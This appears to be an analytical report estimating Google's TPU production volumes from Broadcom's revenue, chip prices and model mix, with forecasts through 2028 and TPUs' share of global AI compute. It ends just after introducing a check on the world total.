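# Google TPU production volumes and their share of global AI compute

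## What are TPUs, and how can their output be estimated when Google does not publish it?

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for training AI models and for running trained models, which is called inference. It is a type of AI accelerator, a chip built mainly for such work. The best-known AI accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google's research lab, Google DeepMind, trains and runs its models on TPUs. The rest of the company uses them for its own machine learning, and outside customers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use them through Google's cloud business.

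Google designs the high-level architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns this into a physical design and manages the supply, including placing orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes the silicon. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom. The arrangement dates from 2014 and has produced seven generations of the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys and has never had to, but Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue every quarter, and most outside estimates of TPU volumes start from that figure.

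TPUs come in roughly two sizes. The v5e and v6e (Trillium) are smaller, cheaper chips. The v5p and v7 (Ironwood) are larger, have more memory, and each cost two to four times as much as the small chip that preceded them. In 2026 Google launched an eighth generation, with the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference.

TPU models differ so much in computing power that a count of chips means little, so analysts usually convert the count into Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from the research group Epoch AI, calculates H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's peak, then multiplying by the number of chips. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* gives Ironwood's peak as 4.6 quadrillion operations per second. The H100's is about 2 quadrillion, so a million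 Ironwood chips equal 2.3 million H100e. A million v5e chips, at 0.20 H100e each, equal only 200,000. These figures compare theoretical peak speeds, and the useful work a chip does can differ.

The dates and prices below come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database. The H100e ratios are calculated from the table of quarterly shipments that Epoch AI generated in January 2026.

| Model | Preview date | Estimated price to Google, median (range) | H100e per chip |
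|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | August 2023 | $2,700 ($2,000–3,500) | 0.20 |
| v5p | December 2023 | $6,000 ($5,000–7,600) | 0.46 |
| v6e (Trillium) | October 2024 | $4,100 ($3,400–5,000) | 0.93 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | November 2025 | $12,000 ($9,800–14,700) | 2.3 |

### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Epoch AI estimates TPU volumes by working out how much Google paid Broadcom and dividing by what a TPU costs. Neither number is public.

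Broadcom's "AI semiconductor revenue" comes from the custom accelerators it supplies to a few large customers, which it calls XPUs, and from networking hardware that links accelerators together. TPUs are among these XPUs. Broadcom's executives have told investors that XPUs account for roughly 65 to 70% of the total. AI semiconductor revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, which ended in early November of that year, so XPUs brought in roughly $8 to 8.5 billion.

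The next step is to separate Google's spending from that of Broadcom's other XPU customers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes Google and Meta were the two main buyers and subtracts the roughly $987 million that Meta reported spending with Broadcom that year, which leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google. This estimate depends on having the right list of customers. Broadcom had three established XPU customers in September 2025, and Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth into 2026 and Beyond* (2025) described them as "believed to be" Google, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If ByteDance was already buying in 2024, its spending should be subtracted too.

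Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Broadcom gave the XPU share as 65% in its third quarter, and the estimate applies that share to the whole year, which gives $13 billion. Google accounted for about 90% of this, or about $12 billion.

The 90% figure is the least certain of these inputs, but Epoch AI supports it with several estimates. Google's capital expenditure rose by roughly 75%, from $52 billion in 2024 to between $91 and $93 billion in 2025. If its spending with Broadcom grew at the same rate, it would have reached $12 to 13 billion. Other analysts' models put that spending at $11 to 13 billion. The bank HSBC forecast that Google would make up 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. Google's share was probably higher in 2025, at 85% or more, because Broadcom was taking on more work for other customers in 2026. All of these estimates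 are inferences, and the one based on capital expenditure assumes that TPUs remained a constant share of Google's budget, but their results are similar.

The 2025 fractions do not apply to 2026. Broadcom told investors to expect $10.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in its second fiscal quarter of that year, with networking rising to about 40% of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a companion dataset on the components of AI chips therefore takes $6.4 billion as the XPU part and assigns 85% of that, or about $5.5 billion, to Google. On these assumptions, Google's chips account for about 51% of Broadcom's AI revenue, compared with 58% in fiscal 2025. Scaling up the 2025 estimate in line with Broadcom's AI revenue would therefore overstate TPU spending by about 15%.

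### What a TPU costs

To convert dollars into a number of chips, Epoch AI first estimates what Broadcom pays to have each TPU model made. This bill of materials has four components: the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory beside it, the advanced packaging that joins the two, and a last category covering assembly, testing and auxiliary parts such as the circuit board and power delivery.

Analysts know the inputs reasonably well even though the contracts are secret. TSMC prints dies on silicon wafers, and Epoch AI uses a figure of about $20,000, within a range of $17,000 to $22,000, for a wafer made with the 3-nanometer process. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies. TPUs use a version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging process that costs around $12,000 per wafer. The cost estimates also allow for packaging failures, which waste the die and the memory too. Memory is the largest expense, making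 up about 60% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent on chip components in 2025. This helps to explain why a v5p costs $2,300 to $2,900 to make and a v5e only $950 to $1,400.

Broadcom then adds its profit. Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, so the price equals the cost divided by one minus the margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin.

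Epoch AI allows for Broadcom margins between 50 and 65%. An Ironwood chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, so a fixed budget would buy 30% fewer chips at the higher margin. The evidence on the margin is a series of remarks and estimates. Early in 2024, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then about 75%. During 2025, Broadcom repeatedly described margins on its custom AI chips (XPUs) as lower than that, and the bank UBS put them at 55%. When an analyst suggested 45 to 50% on the earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan disagreed and said that AI chips would be fairly consistent with the rest of Broadcom's semiconductor business, which suggests 60 to 65%. Tan benefits if investors believe the higher number, though a chief executive can't stray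 far from the truth on an earnings call.

The price estimates leave out networking hardware, which Broadcom counts separately from XPU revenue. This keeps the two sides of the division consistent.

### The production mix

The calculation requires an average price because Google buys several TPU models at once, at prices from under $3,000 to about $12,000. That average depends on the production mix, which is the share of each model in Broadcom's deliveries in a given quarter. Neither company publishes the mix.

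Epoch AI estimates the mix of TPU versions from product launch dates, industry reporting and conversations with experts. TPU production seems to switch to a new generation much faster than Nvidia, which usually sells old and new generations side by side for several quarters. Production of the smaller chips seems to have moved from v5e to v6e around the end of 2024, with little overlap. The larger chips are produced in parallel on their own schedule. Launch dates are an imperfect guide because production tends to start before Google shows a chip publicly. The v5e, for example, was being produced in meaningful numbers several months before its preview in August 2023.

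All of these inputs are uncertain, so the final step is a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks a random value from the plausible range for each input (revenue, Google's share, production cost, margin, mix), calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is the 90% interval, which should have a 90% chance of containing the true figure if the input ranges are sound. Most intervals in the database run from about two-thirds of the median to about 1.5 times the median.

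For the third quarter of 2025, when production of Ironwood (v7) was just starting, Epoch AI estimated 729,000 v6e chips (interval 563,000 to 921,000) and 51,000 v7 chips (interval 24,000 to 78,000). The v7 range is much wider in proportion because outsiders had little information about how fast production was increasing. The v7 made up under 7% of the quarter's TPUs but already provided 15% of their computing power.

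Broadcom's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's chips evenly over its days and then assigns them to calendar quarters. This puts a small share of chips in the wrong quarter when output is changing quickly.

### Why units and computing power go wrong separately

We can gauge how much the mix of models matters by supposing that Google had spent all of the $12 billion for fiscal 2025 on a single model at the median price.

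| If every TPU were a | Number of chips | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 4.4 million | 0.9 million H100e |
| v5p | 2.0 million | 0.9 million H100e |
| v6e | 2.9 million | 2.7 million H100e |
| v7 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million H100e |

The same money buys anywhere from one million to more than four million chips, depending on the model. The computing power it buys also varies by a factor of three, but not in proportion to the number of chips. Either v5 model provides about a third as much computing power per dollar as the v6e, while the v6e and v7 provide similar amounts.

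The error from assuming the wrong mix depends on which chips the estimator confuses. Mistaking v6e production for v7 production cuts the estimated unit count by about two thirds but the estimated computing power by only about 15%. Mistaking v6e for v5e raises the unit count by half and cuts the computing power by two thirds. Realistic errors are smaller. If one chip in ten was a v7 and the rest were v6e, the average price would be $4,890, and $12 billion would buy 2.45 million chips with a combined computing power of 2.6 million H100e. That is 16% fewer chips and 4% less computing power than the same money would buy if every chip were a v6e.

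Epoch AI's *Changelog* entry for January 29, 2026 describes a new version of its TPU model, revised after feedback from experts to assume quicker switches to new generations. In this version, the v5e disappears by the end of 2024, the v6e is dominant by the first quarter of 2025, and the v7 begins to replace it in the third. The revision also lowered the upper end of the range for Broadcom's margin after fiscal 2023 from 70% to 65%. With these changes, estimated TPU computing power rose by 36%, the number of chips by 5%, and their total cost by less than 3%.

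The table above helps explain that result. Moving money from v5e to v6e triples the computing power it buys while reducing the number of chips. Lower margins mean lower prices and therefore more chips, which probably offset that reduction, although Epoch AI does not separate the two effects. The estimate of Google's computing power moved by more than a third because people who know the industry had given better advice about which chips were produced when, even though Broadcom had not restated its revenue. Epoch AI has updated the database again since then, most recently on November 24, 2026 according to its *AI chips*, so two TPU figures with different dates may rest on different assumptions as well as different data.

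A real change in the mix of TPU models, like an error in estimating that mix, changes the computing power calculated for a given number of chips. Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled because a larger share were powerful models.

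### Where the estimates could be wrong

The mix of chip models remains the weakest input. Epoch AI says that its split relies heavily on conversations with experts and analysts, and that the true split could differ substantially. Its written description also conflicts with its January table. In the description, v5p production holds roughly steady through fiscal 2025. In the table, it drops from 96,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025 to 32,000 in the second and none in the third. Perhaps the description is older than the table. If the description were right, and half a billion dollars that the table assigns to v6e chips in the third quarter had gone to v5p chips instead, the quarter's computing power would be about 9% lower.

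Epoch AI's chip counts can be partly checked against estimates of packaging. Epoch calculates that TSMC would have needed 81,000 CoWoS wafers to package the chips it counts for 2025, and Global Semi Research estimates about 80,000. JP Morgan's figures are higher, at 96,000 for 2025 and 70,000 for 2024, when Epoch's model implies only 51,000. But JP Morgan's figures are for Broadcom as a whole and may include chips for customers such as Meta. The comparison is decent support for the overall scale of production in 2025, though it mainly tests the v6e numbers, since the v7 was still a minority of output.

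Estimates of the v7's price vary more. Google negotiates its prices privately, and large customers may pay less than second-hand reports suggest. One semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000, almost exactly matching Epoch AI's figures, but it put the v7 at $8,000. The news site The Information reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000. A budget of $12 billion would buy 1.5 million chips at $8,000 each, but only 920,000 at $13,000. This difference hardly affects estimates for 2025, when Google bought few v7s, but it matters a good deal for 2026, when production moved to the v7 in volume.

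An error in Google's share of XPU revenue changes the estimates of units and computing power by the same proportion. Had the share in fiscal 2025 been 80% instead of 90%, both would be 11% lower. This uncertainty is likely to grow because Broadcom had confirmed six major XPU customers by May 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported, and does not disclose what each one spends. The buyers of TPUs are also changing. Google Cloud booked its first sales of whole TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. These sales complicate the division because the price of a complete rack covers a lot besides the chips.

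Finally, the method counts chips when Broadcom delivers them, which may be some time before they are switched on. TSMC packages a chip about eight weeks before delivery, and a data center still has to find space and power for it afterwards. Tan told analysts in September 2026 that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but was not sure that customers would deploy the chips on time (Millward, *Broadcom Q3 Results*, 2026). Quarterly shipments were growing so fast that summer that a delay of even three months would leave a sizeable part of Google's newest computing power unused.

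## How many TPUs have been made each year, and how many are forecast?

Dividing Google's estimated spending by the price of its chips gives about 1.0 million TPUs for 2023, 2.2 million for 2024 and 2.35 million for the first ten months of 2025. The table shows sums of the quarterly medians that Epoch AI generated on January 28, 2026. The v4 and v4i are the generation before the v5e.

| Thousands of chips | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to November 2 |
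|---|---|---|---|
| v4 and v4i | 206 | – | – |
| v5e | 796 | 1,451 | 96 |
| v5p | 15 | 522 | 128 |
| v6e (Trillium) | – | 214 | 2,050 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | – | – | 80 |
| **All TPUs** | **1,016** | **2,187** | **2,355** |
| Computing power (thousand H100e) | 193 | 728 | 2,168 |
| H100e per chip | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

The last column ends with Broadcom's fiscal year, so it understates 2025. At the same daily rate, the full-year total would be about 2.8 million chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same H100e measure, puts Google at 976,000 H100e for the whole fourth quarter. Replacing the partial quarter with that figure brings the 2025 total to about 2.8 million H100e, nearly four times the 2024 total.

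### Why computing power rose faster than the number of chips

In the first ten months of 2025, Google made 8% more TPUs than in 2024, with three times the total computing power. Google's spending on TPUs rose by 30%, from about $7.9 billion to $10.3 billion at Epoch AI's median prices, which explains a small part of the increase in computing power. The rest came from the switch to the v6e, which has 4.7 times the computing power of a v5e and costs 1.5 times as much. Google's cost per H100e of TPU capacity fell from around $10,900 in 2024 to $4,750 in 2025.

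The growth from 2023 to 2024 was split more evenly between the number of chips and the power of each chip. Google bought slightly more than twice as many chips, and the average chip was about 75% more powerful. Much of the increase in average power came from the v5p, which supplied a third of the year's computing power from less than a quarter of the chips.

The quarterly figures show how abrupt the switches were.

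| Thousands | v4, v4i | v5e | v5p | v6e | v7 | All TPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 129 | 39 | – | – | – | 168 | 25 |
| Q2 2023 | 66 | 120 | – | – | – | 186 | 33 |
| Q3 2023 | 11 | 249 | – | – | – | 260 | 51 |
| Q4 2023 | – | 388 | 15 | – | – | 403 | 84 |
| Q1 2024 | – | 416 | 83 | – | – | 500 | 121 |
| Q2 2024 | – | 375 | 145 | – | – | 519 | 142 |
| Q3 2024 | – | 358 | 160 | 40 | – | 559 | 183 |
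| Q4 2024 | – | 301 | 134 | 173 | – | 609 | 283 |
| Q1 2025 | – | 96 | 96 | 405 | – | 597 | 440 |
| Q2 2025 | – | – | 32 | 659 | – | 691 | 627 |
| Q3 2025 | – | – | – | 729 | 51 | 781 | 796 |
| October 1 to November 2, 2025 | – | – | – | 256 | 29 | 285 | 306 |

These are medians, and the 90% intervals around them are wide. For the v5e in the last quarter of 2023, the interval runs from 289,000 to 507,000 chips. For the v6e, it runs from 118,000 to 242,000 in the last quarter of 2024 and from 512,000 to 816,000 in the second quarter of 2025. The v5p's interval for the second quarter of 2025 runs from 9,000 to 53,000, a sixfold difference, probably because outsiders could not tell how quickly Google was dropping the chip. Adding quarters together doesn't remove much of this uncertainty because an error in Epoch AI's figure for Broadcom's margin, for instance, would make every quarter wrong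 in the same direction.

Google's 2023 fleet of a million TPUs had the paper performance of only 193,000 H100s, but H100-equivalent (H100e) figures leave out how well chips work together. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in a 2023 article on Google's "AI infrastructure supremacy" that whole systems matter more than single chips. Google links TPUs in very large groups. Peddie gives the size of an Ironwood "superpod" as 9,216 chips, or about 21,000 H100e.

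### The count in 2026

By You's estimate, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. That was 65% more chips and twice the computing power of the second quarter, which implies second-quarter shipments of about 485,000 chips and 1 million H100e.

Google's supplier shipped far fewer TPUs in the spring of 2026 than in the autumn of 2025, and by the third quarter shipments had only returned to the year-earlier level of 781,000. Computing power, however, grew to 2.5 times the earlier figure. An Ironwood costs about three times as much as a v6e, so after the switch to Ironwood a given budget bought fewer chips.

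The average computing power per chip supports this reading. It was about 1.0 H100e in the third quarter of 2025, 2.1 in the second quarter of 2026 and 2.5 in the third. If Broadcom was shipping only v6e and Ironwood chips in the second quarter of 2026, about four in five were Ironwoods. The third-quarter average is higher than Ironwood's 2.3, which suggests that some of the chips were newer. Millward reported that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i that quarter. But both of You's totals are round numbers, and a small change in either would lower the average to 2.3.

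Broadcom's accounts are consistent with the estimate. In its third fiscal quarter, which ended on August 2, 2026, its AI revenue was $16.7 billion, about 50% more than in the previous quarter. XPUs made up 73% of that, or $12.2 billion. HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's XPU revenue in 2026, and Epoch AI assumed 85% for the second quarter. At those shares, Broadcom received $9.5 to $10.4 billion for TPUs in the third quarter. For 800,000 chips, that is $11,900 to $13,000 each, close to the estimated $12,000 for an Ironwood. XPU revenue also rose by roughly 80% from the second quarter to the third, slightly more than the number of chips did, as expected if the chips were getting more expensive. This comparison assumes that You's quarters are Broadcom's fiscal quarters. It is more a consistency check than independent evidence, because the estimate is itself based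 on Broadcom's revenue.

Epoch AI's figures show that Broadcom delivered about 720,000 TPUs in the same months of 2025, so the number of TPUs rose by only about a tenth. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes the company as saying on the same earnings call that XPU shipments were "up over 3.5x year-on-year", but Broadcom was almost certainly measuring dollars.

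Broadcom has also started selling some TPUs in complete racks. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) puts one order, for Anthropic, at $10 billion for 400,000 Ironwoods, or $25,000 per chip. Estimating TPU volumes from these sales at $12,000 per chip would give too high a count, since $2 billion would appear to represent 167,000 chips instead of 80,000.

### Chips that MediaTek supplies

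Google now works with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, as well as Broadcom. The investment newsletter fundaai calls the MediaTek TPU the v8x, or Zebrafish. Epoch AI's model starts from Broadcom's revenue alone, so the counts above exclude any TPUs that Google buys through MediaTek.

This omission hardly matters up to the third quarter of 2026. In late 2025, a failed tape-out (the step at which a finished design goes to the factory) delayed the v8x by several months, and fundaai expected volume production only in the fourth quarter of 2026. It projected 400,000 units for the year, at $4,500 each. If they arrive on schedule, a count based on Broadcom will miss a substantial share of the TPUs delivered in the last months of 2026, and more in 2027.

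Sources disagree on which TPUs are Broadcom's and which are MediaTek's. The Next Web describes the TPU 8i as MediaTek's design, but Broadcom's Hock Tan told analysts that Broadcom was already shipping it. Tan's statement is the better evidence because he was telling investors about his own company's sales.

### Forecasts for 2026 to 2028

Expectations for 2026 rose sharply during 2025. In August, SemiAnalysis told clients about "massive upward revisions" to Google's TPU orders with Broadcom. Peddie reports that production forecasts for 2026 rose from about 2 million chips to about 4 million, with 5 million forecast for 2027 and 7 million for 2028. The market research firm TrendForce predicted growth of over 40% in 2026, which would also give about 4 million if its figure for 2025 was close to Epoch AI's pace of 2.8 million.

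Later forecasts are higher. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reported a forecast in August 2026 that implies a starting volume of about 2.9 million. The highest numbers are in The Next Web, which attributes them to Google without giving a source. *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (TechSpot, 2026), filed under "rumor mill", describes a research note from the Taiwanese broker Fubon, which expects Google to deploy 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs (v9) in 2028. Fubon expects Nvidia's data center GPU shipments to grow from 8.2 million in 2026 to 12.4 million in 2028, so Google would deploy about as many TPUs that year as Nvidia ships data center GPUs.

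| Reported by | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peddie | about 4 million | 5 million | 7 million |
| The Next Web | 4.3 million | 10 million | over 35 million |
| Duprey (August 2026) | – | 8.8 million | – |
| TechSpot, from Fubon (July 2026) | – | – | 12–15 million (v9) |
| fundaai, MediaTek's chip only | 0.4 million | 2.5 million or more | – |

Most of 2026 has passed, so the first column can be partly checked. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI revenue in its fourth fiscal quarter and about $58 billion for the fiscal year, according to Millward. Subtracting the other three quarters from the year leaves roughly $8.5 billion for the first. No chip count is available for that quarter, which falls between late 2025 (0.8 million chips a quarter) and spring 2026 (0.49 million). The fourth-quarter figure below assumes that Broadcom ships as many TPUs per dollar of AI revenue as in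 the third.

| Broadcom's fiscal 2026 | AI revenue | TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | about $8.5 billion | 0.5–0.8 million (assumed) |
| Second quarter | about $11 billion | 0.49 million |
| Third quarter | $16.7 billion | 0.80 million |
| Fourth quarter | $21.7 billion (company forecast) | about 1.0 million (extrapolated) |
| Year | about $58 billion | 2.8–3.1 million |

Switching from the fiscal year to the calendar year replaces the last two months of 2025 with the busier last two months of 2026, which raises the total to about 3.2 million. Adding MediaTek's 400,000 would make it 3.6 million. The forecasts of 4.0 and 4.3 million are 10 to 20% higher, which is well within the method's error. They may also be higher because they include chips as soon as they leave the factory, about two months before delivery, at a time when production is growing fast. However, Broadcom planned to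 accelerate its Ironwood shipments to Anthropic in the fourth quarter, and if many of those chips were shipped in racks, the extrapolated figure of one million is too high.

We can apply the same rule of thumb to later years, with less confidence. Tan said Broadcom had enough supply to double its AI revenue to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and again to $230 billion in fiscal 2028. At the third quarter's ratio of TPUs to revenue, $115 billion would correspond to 5.5 million TPUs. Adding 2.5 million from MediaTek brings the total to 8 million. If we instead add the 4 to 5 million that fundaai says Google and MediaTek are aiming for, the total is around 10 million. So 8.8 million in 2027 looks attainable, and Peddie's 5 million looks low unless it leaves MediaTek out.

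For 2028 the ratio gives 11 million TPUs from Broadcom, so MediaTek would need to supply only 1 to 4 million to reach Fubon's 12 to 15 million. But the ratio probably won't hold that long. Tan expects OpenAI to become Broadcom's second-largest XPU customer with its own chip, Jalapeno, which would reduce the TPU share of the revenue. The v9 will also have four compute dies and will presumably cost more than an Ironwood. Fubon's range therefore seems optimistic but possible. The figure of 35 million is inconsistent with Broadcom's revenue. Even if the entire $230 billion came from TPUs, with nothing from networking or other customers, 35 million chips would have to sell for about $6,600 each, a little over half the price of an Ironwood.

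Forecasts of unit numbers are also becoming harder to interpret. Lin (2026) reported in *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* that Google is shortening the time between TPU products to six months. With several models in production and new ones arriving that often, two analysts could forecast the same number of chips but very different amounts of computing power.

### The limits set by packaging and memory

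Whether Google gets the chips in these forecasts depends heavily on advanced packaging, most clearly for MediaTek's v8x. In fundaai's baseline, the expected supply of TSMC's CoWoS packaging would allow 2.5 million units in 2027. The higher target of 4 to 5 million depends on TSMC allocating more.

Epoch AI estimated that the TPUs of 2025 used 81,000 CoWoS wafers, which works out to about 35 chips per wafer. At that rate, 12 million chips in 2028 would need roughly 340,000 wafers, more than four times as many. The true requirement would be higher, because most of the 2025 chips were the small v6e, and fewer of the large v9 packages will fit on a wafer. Fubon itself expects Google's plans for 2028 to require more than double the capacity it needs in 2027.

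Fubon's analysts doubt that TSMC can meet this demand alone and think Intel's contract manufacturing business could help. TechSpot cites reports that Intel has already won orders covering millions of TPUs, after Google tested Intel's packaging. But Google can't simply send Intel the chips TSMC has no room for, because a package designed around Intel's EMIB technology is not directly compatible with the version of CoWoS that TSMC uses for large multi-die chips. Google has to choose a packager while it is still designing the chip, or pay for two package designs.

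Tan said that, besides the packaging shortage, Broadcom faces a bottleneck in substrates, the layered boards on which packaged chips sit, and expects a facility in Singapore to ease the substrate bottleneck somewhat in fiscal 2027. Memory is also scarce. Broadcom does not supply it, Millward reported, but customers who cannot get enough memory may be unable to use Broadcom's chips.

Tan's remark could also affect the TPU counts. In pricing a TPU, Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom buys the high-bandwidth memory inside the package and passes on the cost. If Google has started to buy that memory itself, Broadcom is receiving less for each TPU than Epoch AI assumes, and its revenue corresponds to more chips than Epoch AI has counted. But Tan may have meant only the ordinary memory elsewhere in a server.

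## What share of the world's AI compute do TPUs provide?

TPUs provide roughly a fifth of the world's AI computing power, but they make up a larger share of AI chips and a much smaller share of the spending on them. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's January 2026 table of quarterly sales.

| TPUs as a percentage of Nvidia's AI chips | 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
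| Number of chips | 57% | 76% |
| Computing power (H100e) | 22% | 34% |
| Money spent | 9% | 9% |

Chip counts overstate Google's share of AI compute because most TPUs are small. Two thirds of the TPUs made in 2024 were v5e chips, and the average TPU that year had 0.33 H100e of computing power, compared with 0.87 for the average Nvidia chip. The gap would have been wider without the H20, which made up a quarter of Nvidia's chips and counts as only 0.15 H100e. Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with US export rules for China.

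TPUs' share of spending is low because Google pays much less for the same computing power. In 2024 it paid about $10,900 per H100e, while Nvidia's customers paid about $25,800. By the third quarter of 2025 the figures were $4,500 and $16,600. Part of the difference is profit, because Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, against roughly 60% for Broadcom, so the same parts cost 1.6 times as much from Nvidia. Nvidia's revenue also includes some server components, and its price covers the design of the whole chip, whereas Google pays its own TPU architects separately. TPUs therefore look small in any ranking of chip companies by revenue, and the switch to the v6e raised their computing power relative to Nvidia's by half without changing their share of spending.

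With the other companies in the table (Amazon, AMD and Huawei) included, TPUs made up about 32% of the whole market's chips, 21% of its computing power and 7% of its spending in the third quarter of 2025. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) gives an independent estimate of $58 billion for the AI processor and accelerator market that quarter, somewhat above the roughly $50 billion in Epoch AI's table. TPUs would be 6% of the $58 billion.

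### The share of output and the share of the stock

TPUs made up about 14% of the computing power that chip companies delivered in 2024. The share rose to 17% in the first quarter of 2025 and 21% in the second and third, as the v6e replaced the v5e in production. These percentages cover only new chips. TPUs' share of the computing power of all chips delivered so far changes more slowly, because that total includes chips from the years when TPUs were weaker.

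Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) is the best source for the stock at the end of 2025. It estimates that TPUs had a combined computing power of almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The world total was about 20 million H100e, so TPUs provided just under a fifth. The interval corresponds to a share of roughly 16 to 23%.

Google's own share was larger, at about 5 million H100e or roughly 25% of the world total, because Google also buys Nvidia chips, partly to rent out. This made it the world's largest owner of AI compute. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total. The figure of a fifth counts TPUs, whoever owns them, while the figure of a quarter counts all the AI chips Google owns. Until the end of 2025, Google owned practically all TPUs, but it now sells some outright, so TPUs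 can gain share without Google's holdings growing.

"Almost 4 million" is a figure in H100e, but it is also easy to misread as a number of chips. Between late 2022 and early November 2025, Broadcom delivered about 5.7 million TPUs, with a computing power of 3.1 million H100e. At the autumn's pace, the total would have reached about 6.2 million chips by the end of December, and Voronoi's figure for the fourth quarter brings their computing power to about 3.8 million H100e. Writing "3.8 million TPUs" would therefore undercount the chips by more than a third.

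The world total and the TPU stock should also be from the same date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) put the world total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, but its data for Nvidia and Google stopped in late October or early November. Dividing the December TPU stock by that total would give about 25%, which is incorrect for TPUs, although it happens to match Google's share.

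Not all of these chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that operating capacity at the end of 2025 was 16 million H100e if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and 12 million if they take two. With a one-quarter delay, Google had about 4 million H100e in operation, still a quarter of the total. The TPU share falls slightly, to between 17 and 18%, because so many TPUs were new.

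In 2024 Epoch AI estimated Google's TPU stock at around 650,000 H100e, a figure still in circulation. The estimate relied mainly on a SemiAnalysis report that Google had "millions" of TPUs in data centers drawing over one gigawatt. Epoch AI converted the power into computing speed by assuming that the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPU v4, and it compared chips by their 16-bit speed instead of their 8-bit speed. The newer table, built from Broadcom's revenue, adds up to 652,000 H100e by the end of September 2024. The close agreement is partly luck, since the table leaves out TPUs from before late 2022. The old estimate was reasonable for its date, but Google's TPU stock grew nearly sixfold over the next fifteen months.

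### Have TPUs gained share in 2026?

TPUs gain share only if their output grows faster than the whole industry's. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year covered the period since 2022, so it included the surge.

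TPU output grew 4.4-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, much faster than the industry. Over the following year it grew 2.5-fold, to reach You's estimate of 2 million H100e for the third quarter of 2026. The world totals for 2026 in this table are extrapolations that apply the 2.5-fold trend to the same quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | TPU output (million H100e) | World output (million H100e) | TPU share |
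|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 14% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.80 | 3.7 | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.0 | about 7.3 | about 14% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2.0 | about 9.3 | about 21% |

So TPUs seem to have lost ground in the spring of 2026, during the change from the v6e to Ironwood, and recovered it in the summer. Their share over the second and third quarters together was about 18%. A single quarter is a poor guide because one company can double its output in three months. The dates are also uncertain. You's third quarter may be Broadcom's fiscal quarter, which ended on August 2. If so, the right comparison is with the late spring and early summer of 2025, and the share is nearer 25%.

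The summer figure may also partly reflect the timing of Nvidia's chip releases. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the fiscal quarter ending in July, and that a lull between generations may have slowed growth in total capacity. Google was moving to more powerful chips during that lull.

By a rough estimate, TPUs still seem to make up a little under a fifth of the world's stock of AI compute in 2026. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li 2026) reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which would take it from about 12 million H100e to about 31 million. TPUs provided 3.8 million H100e in December 2025, and adding about 1 million in each of the next two quarters makes 5.8 million, or 19% of the total. The first-quarter figure is a guess based on the quarters on either side of it, but even a 50% error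 there would change the share by less than two percentage points.

### How reliable is the world total?

A share can be wrong because the total is wrong, and two companies have disclosed numbers that allow a check.

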